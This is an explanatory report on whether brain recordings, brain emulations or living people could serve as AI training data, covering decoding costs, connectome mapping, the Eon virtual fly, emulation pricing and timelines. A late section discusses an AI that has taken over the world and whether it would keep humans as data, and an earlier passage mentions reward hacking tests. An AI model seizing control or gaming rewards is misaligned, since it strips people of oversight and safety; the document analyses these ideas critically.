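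The figure of 10 bits per second is also disputed. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* argues that movement alone needs about 465 bits per second. Its calculation takes 14 groups of joints, gives each of them ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465

Paradromics makes brain implants, so it has an interest in high numbers, and its figure of 465 is probably too high. Joints move smoothly and together, so most of their positions can be predicted from their positions a tenth of a second earlier. Even if 465 were right, it would not help the case for brain data much, because a camera can film people moving.

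### What would more hours cost?

Meta reports that Brain2Qwerty's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment that recorded 175 hours of EEG from one person reading aloud. *Cephalonauts One* (2026) provides 30 hours of fMRI from each of three people listening to French podcasts. It also reports that decoding kept improving with more data from the same person, with no clear sign of levelling off.

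This sounds like good news, and for science it is. It also means that each improvement costs more than the one before:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₂(hours)

Here *a* is the accuracy after one hour and *b* is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the hours adds. Suppose *b* is 3 and a decoder gets 61% of words right after ten hours per person. Reaching 91% would take ten more doublings, or 10,240 hours per person, which is 1,280 eight-hour days. At $500 an hour, the first three points would cost $5,000 and the last three would cost $2.56 million. If *b* were 6, reaching 91% would take five doublings, or 320 hours. Whether further gains are affordable therefore depends heavily on *b*, and knowing that accuracy is still rising isn't enough to tell. The line also has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

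*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Brain2Qwerty's second version, suggests that more data could partly close the gap with implants. According to The Decoder, implants get fewer than 2% of words wrong in typing, compared with 39% for Brain2Qwerty.

Language models also get diminishing returns from more data, but their developers could keep multiplying it because people had already written it and put it online. Nobody has a comparable stockpile of brain recordings, and each new hour of recording occupies a person and a machine for an hour.

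Noise can make brain data even more expensive to collect. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) concludes that noise still limits decoding from a single non-invasive recording, and that usable performance depends on combining several recordings of the same thing. If each sentence needs ten repetitions, an hour of new material takes ten hours to record. Sharing data between people, as LibriBrain100 does, tends to lower the cost.

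### Information that behaviour doesn't show

The better argument for brain data rests on the second half of the test, as does Donoso's hope of capturing hesitation and confidence. Mineault and colleagues suggest that recordings could help most where people can't easily label or explain what they are doing, as in moral judgement or a driver's reaction to a sudden danger. They also mention cases where someone's behaviour doesn't match their inner state, such as flattery.

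Some of this information is available more cheaply from behaviour, though. i-SCOOP reports that Brain2Qwerty's volunteers slowed down before typing errors, with the gap between keystrokes growing from 49 to 111 milliseconds. Any computer can record these gaps. Hesitation may show up in the timing even when it leaves no trace in the finished text, so brain data should be compared with all the behaviour a developer could collect, including pauses and deletions.

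Other hidden information may be beyond today's sensors. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes an attempt to decode one person's inner speech using EEG and MEG. The results were essentially at chance, even though the vocabulary had only five words and the dataset was unusually large. Behaviour doesn't reveal inner speech, so this is a serious problem for anyone hoping to train AI on unspoken thoughts. Mineault and colleagues also cite a study that fine-tuned language models on fMRI from people making moral decisions and found no benefit. They think the dataset may have been too small.

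In a 2026 essay on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), *Even Perfect Decoder-only BCIs will have less signal and precision*, Strasser argues that better decoding would not solve the problem. People can commit to a choice with their hands, such as by pressing a key, but an idle thought looks much like an intended command. It is also hard to specify by thought alone which of several objects one means, and brain signals drift between sessions, so the decoder needs regular retraining. Strasser estimates that half an hour of recording would reveal only 100 to 1,000 useful bits about a person's tastes, compared with 18,000 if all 10 bits per second were useful. He labels the essay speculative and doesn't show how he arrived at the estimate of 100 to 1,000 bits.

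Most of these are objections to controlling a computer by thought, and some matter less for training. A stray thought could delete a user's file, but in a training set it would be one more noisy example, and perhaps an interesting one. Drift is a problem for both uses. Strasser also accepts that recordings can pick up attention, arousal and the brain's reaction to mistakes, but he doubts that these are worth much because he thinks nearly all the value lies in people's conscious choices.

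Strasser's companion essay, *Read-Only Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI) will have little use*, bears more directly on training data. To teach a decoder what a brain signal means, researchers need examples of the signal paired with the right answer. Strasser observes that they can only get the right answer if the person can express it, such as by saying a word or humming a note, in which case they could record the word or note instead of the brain signal.

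This is a good reason to expect little from decoding as a source of new data, but brain data could still be useful for two reasons. A decoder trained on doubts people report might detect doubts they don't report, although confirming this would take later evidence, such as a change of mind. Brain-tuning doesn't need labels for thoughts, because the recording itself is the training target. But its measured benefits so far are small, and where they were largest, data from Llama 2 could replace the brain recordings. For now, a developer with a fixed budget would do better to pay people for more answers and record how long they take to respond.

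## How close is science to running a human brain on a computer?

Nobody can yet run a faithful copy of any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers can run a simplified model of a whole fly brain. They have also run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but those models don't copy any particular person's brain.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

To emulate a brain, researchers record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and use both to build a computer model that they can test.

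An ideal recording would capture every spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no laboratory has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with that precision. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope, records the most neurons, but it typically takes 1 to 30 images a second and misses individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes can time a spike to the millisecond, but they record far fewer neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future because of physical limits on measurement in living tissue.

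Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect and at how many points (synapses). It shows very little of the synapses' molecules, which help determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

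This makes the third step hard. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B at ten synapses, and B fires if its voltage rises by 6 millivolts. B will fire if each synapse adds 0.7 millivolts, but not if each adds 0.5. The map shows that there are ten synapses but not how much voltage each adds, so the modeller has to find that some other way. Working out what a circuit does from its wiring alone is an unsolved problem.

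To get around this, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that researchers collect both recordings and maps from small animals, learn how structure relates to function, and apply what they learn to large brains that they can map but can't fully record. This requires both kinds of data from the same individual, and such datasets are very rare. Januszewski and Jain wrote in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) that their team at Google had released a preliminary one for a single larval zebrafish.

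| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80%, too slowly to catch every spike |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
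| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Thousands at most |

### The worm and the fly

Researchers published the first wiring map of the C. elegans worm's nervous system in 1986. Forty years later, the best models reproduce only some of the worm's behaviours in a simulated body. A complete wiring map is evidently not enough to emulate even a very small nervous system.

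The fly has a more complicated brain and a newer map. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues, in Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley, published a model of the whole adult fly brain. Each of its neurons follows a simple rule, which is roughly:

new voltage = old voltage − leak + sum of (*n* × *s* × *k*)

The sum runs over the neurons that have just fired. *n* is the number of synapses each one makes onto the target neuron, *s* is +1 if it excites the target and −1 if it inhibits it, and *k* is the strength of a single synapse. When the target neuron's voltage reaches a threshold, it fires and its voltage resets.

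Only *n* comes directly from the wiring map. Another program predicts *s* from the microscope images. The model uses the same threshold and leak speed for every neuron because nobody can measure them cell by cell (*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026).

Despite this, the model works surprisingly well. When researchers switch on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads through the network to a neuron called MN9, which extends the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicts which neurons are active along the way. Scott's group tested these kinds of predictions in living flies by switching on the same neurons with light, and some held up while others failed.

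In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated body. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean off virtual dust, and eating. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

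1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, switch on sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Activity spreads through the model's 140,000 or so neurons.
3. The program reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Real flies have more than a thousand of these.
4. Ready-made controllers turn the commands into movement, which changes what the fly senses.

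The controllers had already learned to imitate a walking fly, so the brain model only had to signal something like "forward" or "left". Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. The flickering visual system in the video had little influence on what the fly did.

Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, said he had told the company not to use the word without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model and made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. Andregg answered that there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope replies that the 2024 model would then have been a partial upload before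 Eon did anything with it.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group released a deliberately absurd counterexample, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's body and trained the links between them by trial and error until the fly walked. *The digital sphinx* shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence of a lifelike brain, but it doesn't directly test Eon's system, because Eon set its links by hand. The paper's reviewers pointed out that a worm's brain produces its own rhythms, which may have helped the fly walk, and said the group should have tried a randomly connected network for comparison.

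The more serious gap for anyone who wants to copy a mind is that Eon's simulated fly has little inner life. Eon Systems writes that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A real fly forms memories and reacts differently to sugar when it has just eaten.

Some projects add learning to a model of the fly's brain. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's wiring as the layout of an artificial network and trained it by trial and error to move a simulated body. Such a network learns from the simulator, not from the life of any fly. A hobby project called DOOMFLY tries something closer to biology. It connects a simulated fly to the video game Doom, and when the player's character is hurt, it stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of about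 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. The project's creator says there is no evidence yet that the fly learns to survive longer, as PlayGround.ru reports in *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*.

DOOMFLY uses a new map of a male fly, published in September 2026, with 166,700 neurons and about 125 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. The nerve cord matters because much of a fly's behaviour doesn't seem to be directed from the brain. A separate map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June, showed that local circuits often control the body parts they serve, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. Future models could replace some of Eon's ready-made controllers with the fly's own wiring.

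### What would it cost to map a mouse?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. In January 2026 Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he thinks there is now a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

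Nearly all of the 2023 estimate was for human checking, so most of the saving has to come from reducing that work. Schons attributes the saving to three techniques. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can show connections that used to require electron microscopes. Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, give neurons distinct colours, making it easier to tell which fragments belong together. Google's PATHFINDER software traces neurons with far fewer errors, and Schons puts its pace at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of checked tissue an hour.

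At that pace, a mouse brain, at about 500 cubic millimetres, would take 7.4 million hours. Even with nothing spent on imaging, a budget of $100 million would provide at most $13 an hour, so the estimate depends on machines doing nearly all the work.

Mapping the male fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same rate per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would take about 18,000 years of labour and a human brain about 23 million. These figures are probably too high, because much of the fly work predates the newest tools, but nobody has yet shown the new techniques working together on a whole mouse brain.

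If they do work, mapping would cost about $1.43 per neuron by Schons's estimate. At that price, a map of a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion. Human neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the price per neuron could well be higher. Before compression, the images alone would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

### Models the size of a human brain

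In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The model ran at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain, so the five minutes of brain time they simulated would have taken ten hours.

They had no wiring map, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which is much too coarse to show individual neurons. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, but Schons says the real number is five to ten times higher.

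A newer simulation, *CerebroSim* (September 2026), also has 86 billion neurons and runs on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. It again takes its long-range wiring from brain scans. The model divides the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each. A scan can suggest how strongly two blocks are connected, but it can't show which neurons in one connect to which neurons in the other.

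Neither model is an emulation of a particular person, because a computer filled in the connections between neurons according to general rules, and neuroscientists generally think that memories are stored largely in the connections between particular neurons. The model based on a scan of a Fudan researcher therefore doesn't contain that researcher's memories. *CerebroSim* also leaves out plasticity, the changes in connections that allow a brain to learn, because too little is known to set its parameters for a whole brain.

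It would be hard to fix this by adjusting the model until it behaved like one particular person. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, notes that simulations of this type take a lot of computing power to run and are poorly suited to fitting an individual, since fitting means running them repeatedly with different settings.

Other teams have used supercomputers to simulate less brain tissue in more detail. A model of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku has about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and reproduces the structure of real neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. These projects are useful for studying epilepsy and other diseases, and they show that computers can handle very large networks. The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle to copying a mind than the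 shortage of computing power.

### When might it happen?

In January 2026 Schons wrote that the first emulation of a human brain was more than a few years away, but would probably arrive within a few decades. He means an emulation that controls a virtual body and behaves just as a real brain would. He expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years. By contrast, Preserving Hope reported in March that many fly neuroscientists had thought uploading a fly was probably decades away.

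Part of this disagreement is about standards. Schons would require a wiring diagram, realistic activity, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, and connections that change with experience. Preserving Hope requires an uploaded fly to do everything the original could, including in new situations. A model could meet the first standard years before anyone could show that it met the second.

Eon is more ambitious than either. It plans to emulate a mouse and then a human-scale brain, and calls the task an engineering sprint. Januszewski and Jain, whose team helped make the male fly map, wrote in September that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach", and did not say when it might become possible.

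Sceptics doubt that a better map of neurons and synapses would be enough. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* writes that it is generally unclear which biological quantities to measure, and in how much detail. Adding detail indiscriminately may not help. The reviewer cites the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to build detailed simulations of rodent brains, as a failure that offers lessons. The reviewer also cites Eve Marder's work on the nervous systems of crabs and lobsters, which has shown that circuits with quite different settings can produce the same rhythm. A model could therefore match an animal's behaviour with the wrong internal settings, and the errors might appear only in a new situation.

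If wiring and a few molecular labels are enough for an emulation, Schons's "few decades" seems reasonable, provided someone pays for the maps. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a large investment could speed up progress considerably. If an emulation also needs the state of individual molecules, today's maps leave out most of what it needs, and the wait could be much longer.

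To test whether a brain map captures what an individual animal has learned, researchers could train one young zebrafish to avoid a coloured light, leave another untrained, map both brains and build a model of each using the same rules. If only the trained fish's model avoided the light, its map would have captured that memory. No one has done this yet, even for a worm.

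## What would an emulated brain add to AI training, and at what cost?

If somebody emulated a human brain, including its ability to learn, developers could use the emulation for work they already pay people to do, such as writing example answers, rating an AI model's answers, or carrying out tasks while a program records every step. They could also distil the emulation's behaviour into a smaller model, which would then run without it.

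### What an emulation could do that a person can't

Paid raters' standards drift over an afternoon. An operator could avoid this drift by restarting an emulation from the same saved state before every question, so that the same person in the same mood rated ten thousand answers. All the ratings would still reflect one person's judgement, including that person's blind spots.

Restarting could also show how close a decision was. If a living rater prefers answer A to answer B, the training program can only push the model towards certainty that A is better. If the emulation included the random variation of real neurons, the operator could rerun the comparison 100 times and might find that it chose A 70 times. For a model that gives A a probability of *q*, the average error would then be:

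L = −0.7 × ln(*q*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when *q* is 0.7, so the model learns that A was only moderately preferred. Distillation between AI models often works like this, because the teacher model can output a probability for every possible answer. The drawback is that the emulation has to run 100 times.

Hardware would limit how fast an emulation could run and how many copies there could be. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that current hardware could run one at up to about five times the speed of a living brain. The computer has to update the neurons for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all its processors must finish one update before any can start the next. At ten times normal speed, they would have 10 microseconds per update, but the calculation alone takes about 11. Each copy would also need roughly 20,000 top-end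 GPUs. Under the forecast the memo uses, 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 20 copies.

### Reading every neuron

The main technical attraction of an emulation is that its operator could save the state of any neuron, because the computer would have to calculate them all. Recordings of a living human brain miss nearly all of its individual neurons. With an emulation, brain-tuning could use exact values from the whole brain instead of a blurred scan. The operator could also change a single neuron, rerun the same second and see what difference it made. That would help to separate the activity that causes a decision from activity that merely accompanies it.

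How much this helps with distillation depends on how the brain is organised. If it divides cleanly into regions, developers could train a small network to replace each one, using the region's input and output spikes as examples. According to the memo, this could be fast and fairly cheap. Training on behaviour alone would give developers information orders of magnitude more slowly, and the cost would rise accordingly.

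The author also thinks a small model could probably learn to predict an emulation's next few seconds at an acceptable cost, but is much less confident that it could learn to predict how a person's beliefs and memories change over months. Capturing those changes might require running the emulation through months or years of its own life.

There is less to learn from a brain than its number of neurons suggests, because many neurons do similar things at the same time. Mineault and colleagues estimated how many independent patterns of activity researchers can reliably detect in recordings, and found about 30 in the worm and hundreds in the larval zebrafish. For the mouse, which has 70 million neurons, they extrapolated to between 10,000 and a million. Richer behaviour and longer recordings might raise these figures. Even the low estimate for the mouse suggests that brain recordings could provide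 far more information than watching a person type.

### The price of an hour

The Fudan simulation gives a first idea of the cost. It used about 14,000 GPUs and ran at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain, so one hour of brain time would take:

14,000 × 120 = 1.68 million GPU-hours

At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, emulating one hour of behaviour would cost about $3.4 million. At 10 bits per second, that hour would produce 36,000 bits of data, or 4.5 kilobytes. A person earning $20 an hour produces the same amount, so the cost of emulation would have to fall about 170,000-fold to match.

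The comparison is too favourable to the Fudan model, which did not think and had no behaviour to record. A faithful model would cost more to run on the same hardware, because it would need several times as many synapses, as well as rules for changing them. But Schons notes in Asimov Press that the simulation was slow mainly because its GPUs had to wait for signals from one another, so better connections and software could reduce the cost a lot.

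The memo's estimate for a future emulation is much lower, at about $40,000 per hour of brain time, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000. Much of the saving comes from updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. A standard simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so at nearly every update no signal has arrived. Once the program skips those updates, memory becomes the limit, because the program still has to store the state of every synapse.

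The author worked out these figures with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls them rough. The central estimate assumes the program can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has confirmed in a detailed brain simulation.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one hour of brain time | Compared with a $20 worker | Useful bits per second needed to match the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
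| Fudan run | $3.4 million | 170,000 times | 1.7 million |
| Memo's central estimate | $40,000 | 2,000 times | 20,000 |

As a rater or a writer of example answers, an emulation would be worse value than living people at either price. The last column shows what its internal states would have to contribute for it to break even. At $40,000 an hour, every 4.3 million neurons would together have to supply one useful bit per second. That is a low rate, but nobody knows how much of the brain's activity would teach an AI anything new. Much of it controls breathing, balance and movement, and some of the rest may duplicate what language models have already learned from text, as the brain-tuning experiment with Llama 2 suggests.

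These prices leave out the cost of making the emulation. Schons's optimistic figure for the first human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, and he says it could easily be ten times too low. If the emulation cost $20 billion and its copies ran for a million hours in total, that would add $20,000 to the cost of each hour. Twenty copies running at normal speed would take nearly six years to reach a million hours.

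### Would an emulation share human values?

Some researchers hope emulation would make AI safer, and $40,000 an hour might be a reasonable price for that. In an early proposal, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay suggested simulating worms, flies and zebrafish in virtual bodies, and studying the emotions that humans share with other mammals. An AI that started with some knowledge of human motives might need fewer examples to learn what people value, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They also suggested giving the simulated animals safety tests designed for AI. One such test looks for "reward hacking", in which a system collects its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, a behavior they compare to addiction.

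Mineault and colleagues discuss two ways of modelling whole brains, including human ones. The first is an "embodied digital twin". Developers train a model to predict brain activity and behaviour from recordings, then connect it to a virtual body. This is a simulation in the terms used here. The second, a "biophysically detailed model", starts from the wiring and physical properties of neurons and is closer to an emulation.

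The safety arguments for brain data and brain emulations are similar. Perhaps only a few of the systems that could behave intelligently would also behave safely around people, and brain data might help developers build those. A detailed model of a human brain might have human-like values and emotions. People could judge it with the same intuitions they use for each other, and if it failed, it might fail in familiar ways. Mineault and colleagues say the premise that brain data could help developers build safe systems still needs careful examination.

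They also warn that emulation would copy human flaws along with strengths. People fight wars, favour their own groups and can be manipulated. Choosing an admirable person to copy (their example is Gandhi) raises hard questions about identity and values, and the copy might turn out differently in new surroundings, as identical twins do. They recommend reproducing only selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This is sensible, but it gives up much of emulation's appeal, which was the hope that a copied brain would bring human values with it without anyone having to work out which features matter.

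Even a copy of a trustworthy person might not be trustworthy. The rules by which a brain changes its own connections are poorly understood, and the memo points out that drugs and lack of sleep can alter memory, mood and judgement. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem like the original at first and then become less like it. More fundamentally, Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, combining data from many brains, in which case they would not preserve any particular person's character.

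Schons began his research on emulation mainly because of AI risk. He thought AI models might act more in line with human values if people could transfer thought and behaviour from human brains into the models. He now writes that he is "less certain about this assumption", given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on uses in science and medicine.

The research might even make AI more dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whole emulations require making partial ones first, which would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. The memo estimates a much smaller effect, with $100 million of emulation research bringing advanced AI forward by about a day. That estimate is based largely on how little recent AI owes to neuroscience, and would be far too low if a partial emulation revealed, for instance,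 how people learn so much from so few examples.

### Will AI get there first?

An emulation is most valuable as a teacher if it can do things that AI can't. Branwen's *WBE and DRL* argued that networks imitating brains could reach general intelligence before emulations did, partly because neural networks were already powerful in 2018 without any brain data, while an emulation would require a scan of a whole brain and enough computing power to run it. Since then, AI has advanced with hardly any help from brain recordings, which strengthens the case for AI arriving first.

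Forecasts for the two technologies are now about two decades apart. If researchers first emulate a small brain such as a fly's, Schons expects a human emulation by the late 2040s, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. In an older model, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated a significant chance of emulation before 2064, provided it is feasible at all.

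The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives one forecaster's median date for when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. That date was mid-2028, down from late 2029 three months earlier. Even if the newer date is ten years too early, AI would still come first on Schons's dates.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also think emulation is unlikely to be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. By December 2024, the 429 people who had answered *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* put the chance at 1.5%.

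In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median probability was 50% for a machine-learning system and 15% for a brain simulation, a category that included emulations. The experts thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience in principle (88% against 70%), but they expected machine learning to come first because much more money and effort goes into it. The survey probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important, and because it asked about consciousness, it is only indirect evidence about which technology will be useful first.

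There are two main replies to the argument from order of arrival. One is that advanced AI could itself speed up emulation. This is why Karnofsky thinks, in Cold Takes, that digital people could come within decades even though neuroscience seems nowhere near them today. The memo breaks down what would have to happen after the arrival of AI that can do most human work:

1. Researchers find out how neurons change over time. This takes 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature.
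2. They scan and emulate at least one mouse and compare it with the living animal, which takes 2 to 4 months.
3. They scan a human brain, which takes another 2 to 4 months and thousands of microscopes.

The steps would take 7 to 20 months in total if nothing went badly wrong, though the author thinks they could take several years. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process that much, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. Even if AI did make emulation possible sooner, the AI that helped to make the emulation would already be better than most people at most work by the time it ran, and would have little to learn about chemistry from an emulated chemist.

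The other reply is that governments could pause AI. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought emulation could come before human-level AI only if countries coordinated such a pause. It would have to last a long time. The memo's author considers a pause that begins once AI is nearly capable enough to do the emulation research, and assumes that the work then takes 12 months. If the pause had the same risk of collapsing every month and lasted 12 months on average, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving that long. Starting early would help only a little:

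gain ≈ *h* × Δ × e^(−*hT*)

Here *h* is the monthly risk of collapse, *T* is the 12 months of work and Δ is the number of months saved by research done beforehand. The author estimates that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months. This would raise the chance of finishing in time by at most 0.9 percentage points, when *h* = 1/12. A pause that began today, with AI that can't yet do the research, might have to last for decades.

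### Data or worker?

If a developer had a working emulation of a skilled engineer, it could make a thousand copies and give them engineering work, without training a new model. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines his digital people in a virtual office with a virtual screen and keyboard, answering emails and joining video calls like any other remote employee.

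Price is one reason to train a model anyway. The memo cites an estimate that doing the brain's useful work might take only about a thousandth of the computing power that a detailed emulation needs. If a smaller model could capture all of that saving, an hour of work would cost about $40 instead of $40,000. Nobody knows whether a model could save that much. An employer could also use both, by recording everything the emulation did at work and training a model on the records.

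Employers might also prefer a trained model to an emulation if they had to pay the emulation and get its permission before copying it. In Karnofsky's optimistic scenario, digital people have full legal rights and earn money. Without those rights, employers would have less reason to replace an emulation with a model, but the emulation would be at much greater risk of mistreatment.

Both uses compete with ordinary AI. The memo estimates that the 20,000 GPUs that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. It concludes that emulations, even distilled ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, and that the only case for them would be a need for a human being in particular. For example, a developer might want to know how a certain person would judge a new situation, or how people's values change when they have years to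 reflect. Asking living people would be much cheaper for most questions of this kind.

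## Would a powerful AI keep people, or copies of them, as a source of data?

A developer who wants to know what people think has to ask them, and usually pay them. An AI that had taken over the world wouldn't have to pay, and some people hope it would value what it could learn from humanity enough to keep humanity alive. This hope treats three separate claims as one: that such an AI would keep data about people, that it would keep people alive, and that it would treat them well. Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the next, since records of a species can outlast the species, as museum records of the dodo have.

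### The case that an AI would need people

*AI Needs Us?*, a forum essay subtitled "Information Theory and Humans as data", assumes that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would want to learn as much as it could. Its model of humanity, like any map, would leave something out. The essay then uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but the shortest program that prints a million random coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the list of flips. The essay suggests that a human life may be more like the coin flips, so a complete description of it would be about as long as the life itself.

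The essay also argues that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to let them run. In snooker, for example, the first few collisions between balls are easy to predict, but small errors grow with each one. By the ninth collision, a correct prediction has to account for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and by the 56th, for every particle in the universe. If human society is at least as hard to predict, an AI could learn what people will do next only by watching them. The essay adds that simulations accurate enough to replace people might themselves be conscious, in which case switching them off would be a kind of killing.

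Elon Musk has a similar hope for his company xAI. In July 2023 he said that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. In 2026 he argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that getting rid of humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, but the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity", including how people might develop in future.

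The argument is stronger because an AI would gain little by removing people. They would only have to be worth more to it than that small gain, even if they weren't the most interesting thing in the universe. Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, makes much the same case in a letter to a future AI, according to proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*. He tells the AI that human bodies contain few useful atoms, while people could take part in simulations of how civilisations develop and die out, which he says it would want to run before it met any other civilisation in space. Turchin puts the chance of winning over a hostile AI at 1%.

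The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber often appears on the same side. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Taking the AI’s Perspective*, he proposed giving superintelligent AI a single goal, to find simple explanations for everything it observes, and expected it to value people because they produce science and art. (If Anyone Builds It is the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.)

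Schmidhuber himself claims less than this. He wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017) that some AIs would stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but that most would be more interested in space. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that superintelligent AIs would be interested mainly in one another, and that being smarter than ants doesn't make people kill them all. On this view, AI doesn't need people for anything, and humanity survives because AI is mostly interested in other things.

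### What happens to models that train on their own output

A well-known result seems to support the idea that AI needs people. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of models, each trained on text or images that the previous one had produced. The models developed irreversible defects, and rare kinds of content disappeared, an effect known as model collapse. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse* describes one test that began with text about medieval architecture and produced a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

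A toy case shows why rare things go first. Suppose one person in a hundred would give some unusual answer to a question, and each new model learns from 100 answers that the previous model gave. The chance that the unusual answer is missing from a batch is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an answer is missing from a batch, a model that copies the frequencies in that batch will never give that answer, and neither will any model after it. Larger batches delay the loss but don't prevent it. Over enough generations, every answer but one drops out. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the equivalent for a bell curve, whose width shrinks to zero.

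Model collapse happens when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse if researchers kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that pure replacement leads to collapse however large the batches are, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. In *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), training stays stable once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold.

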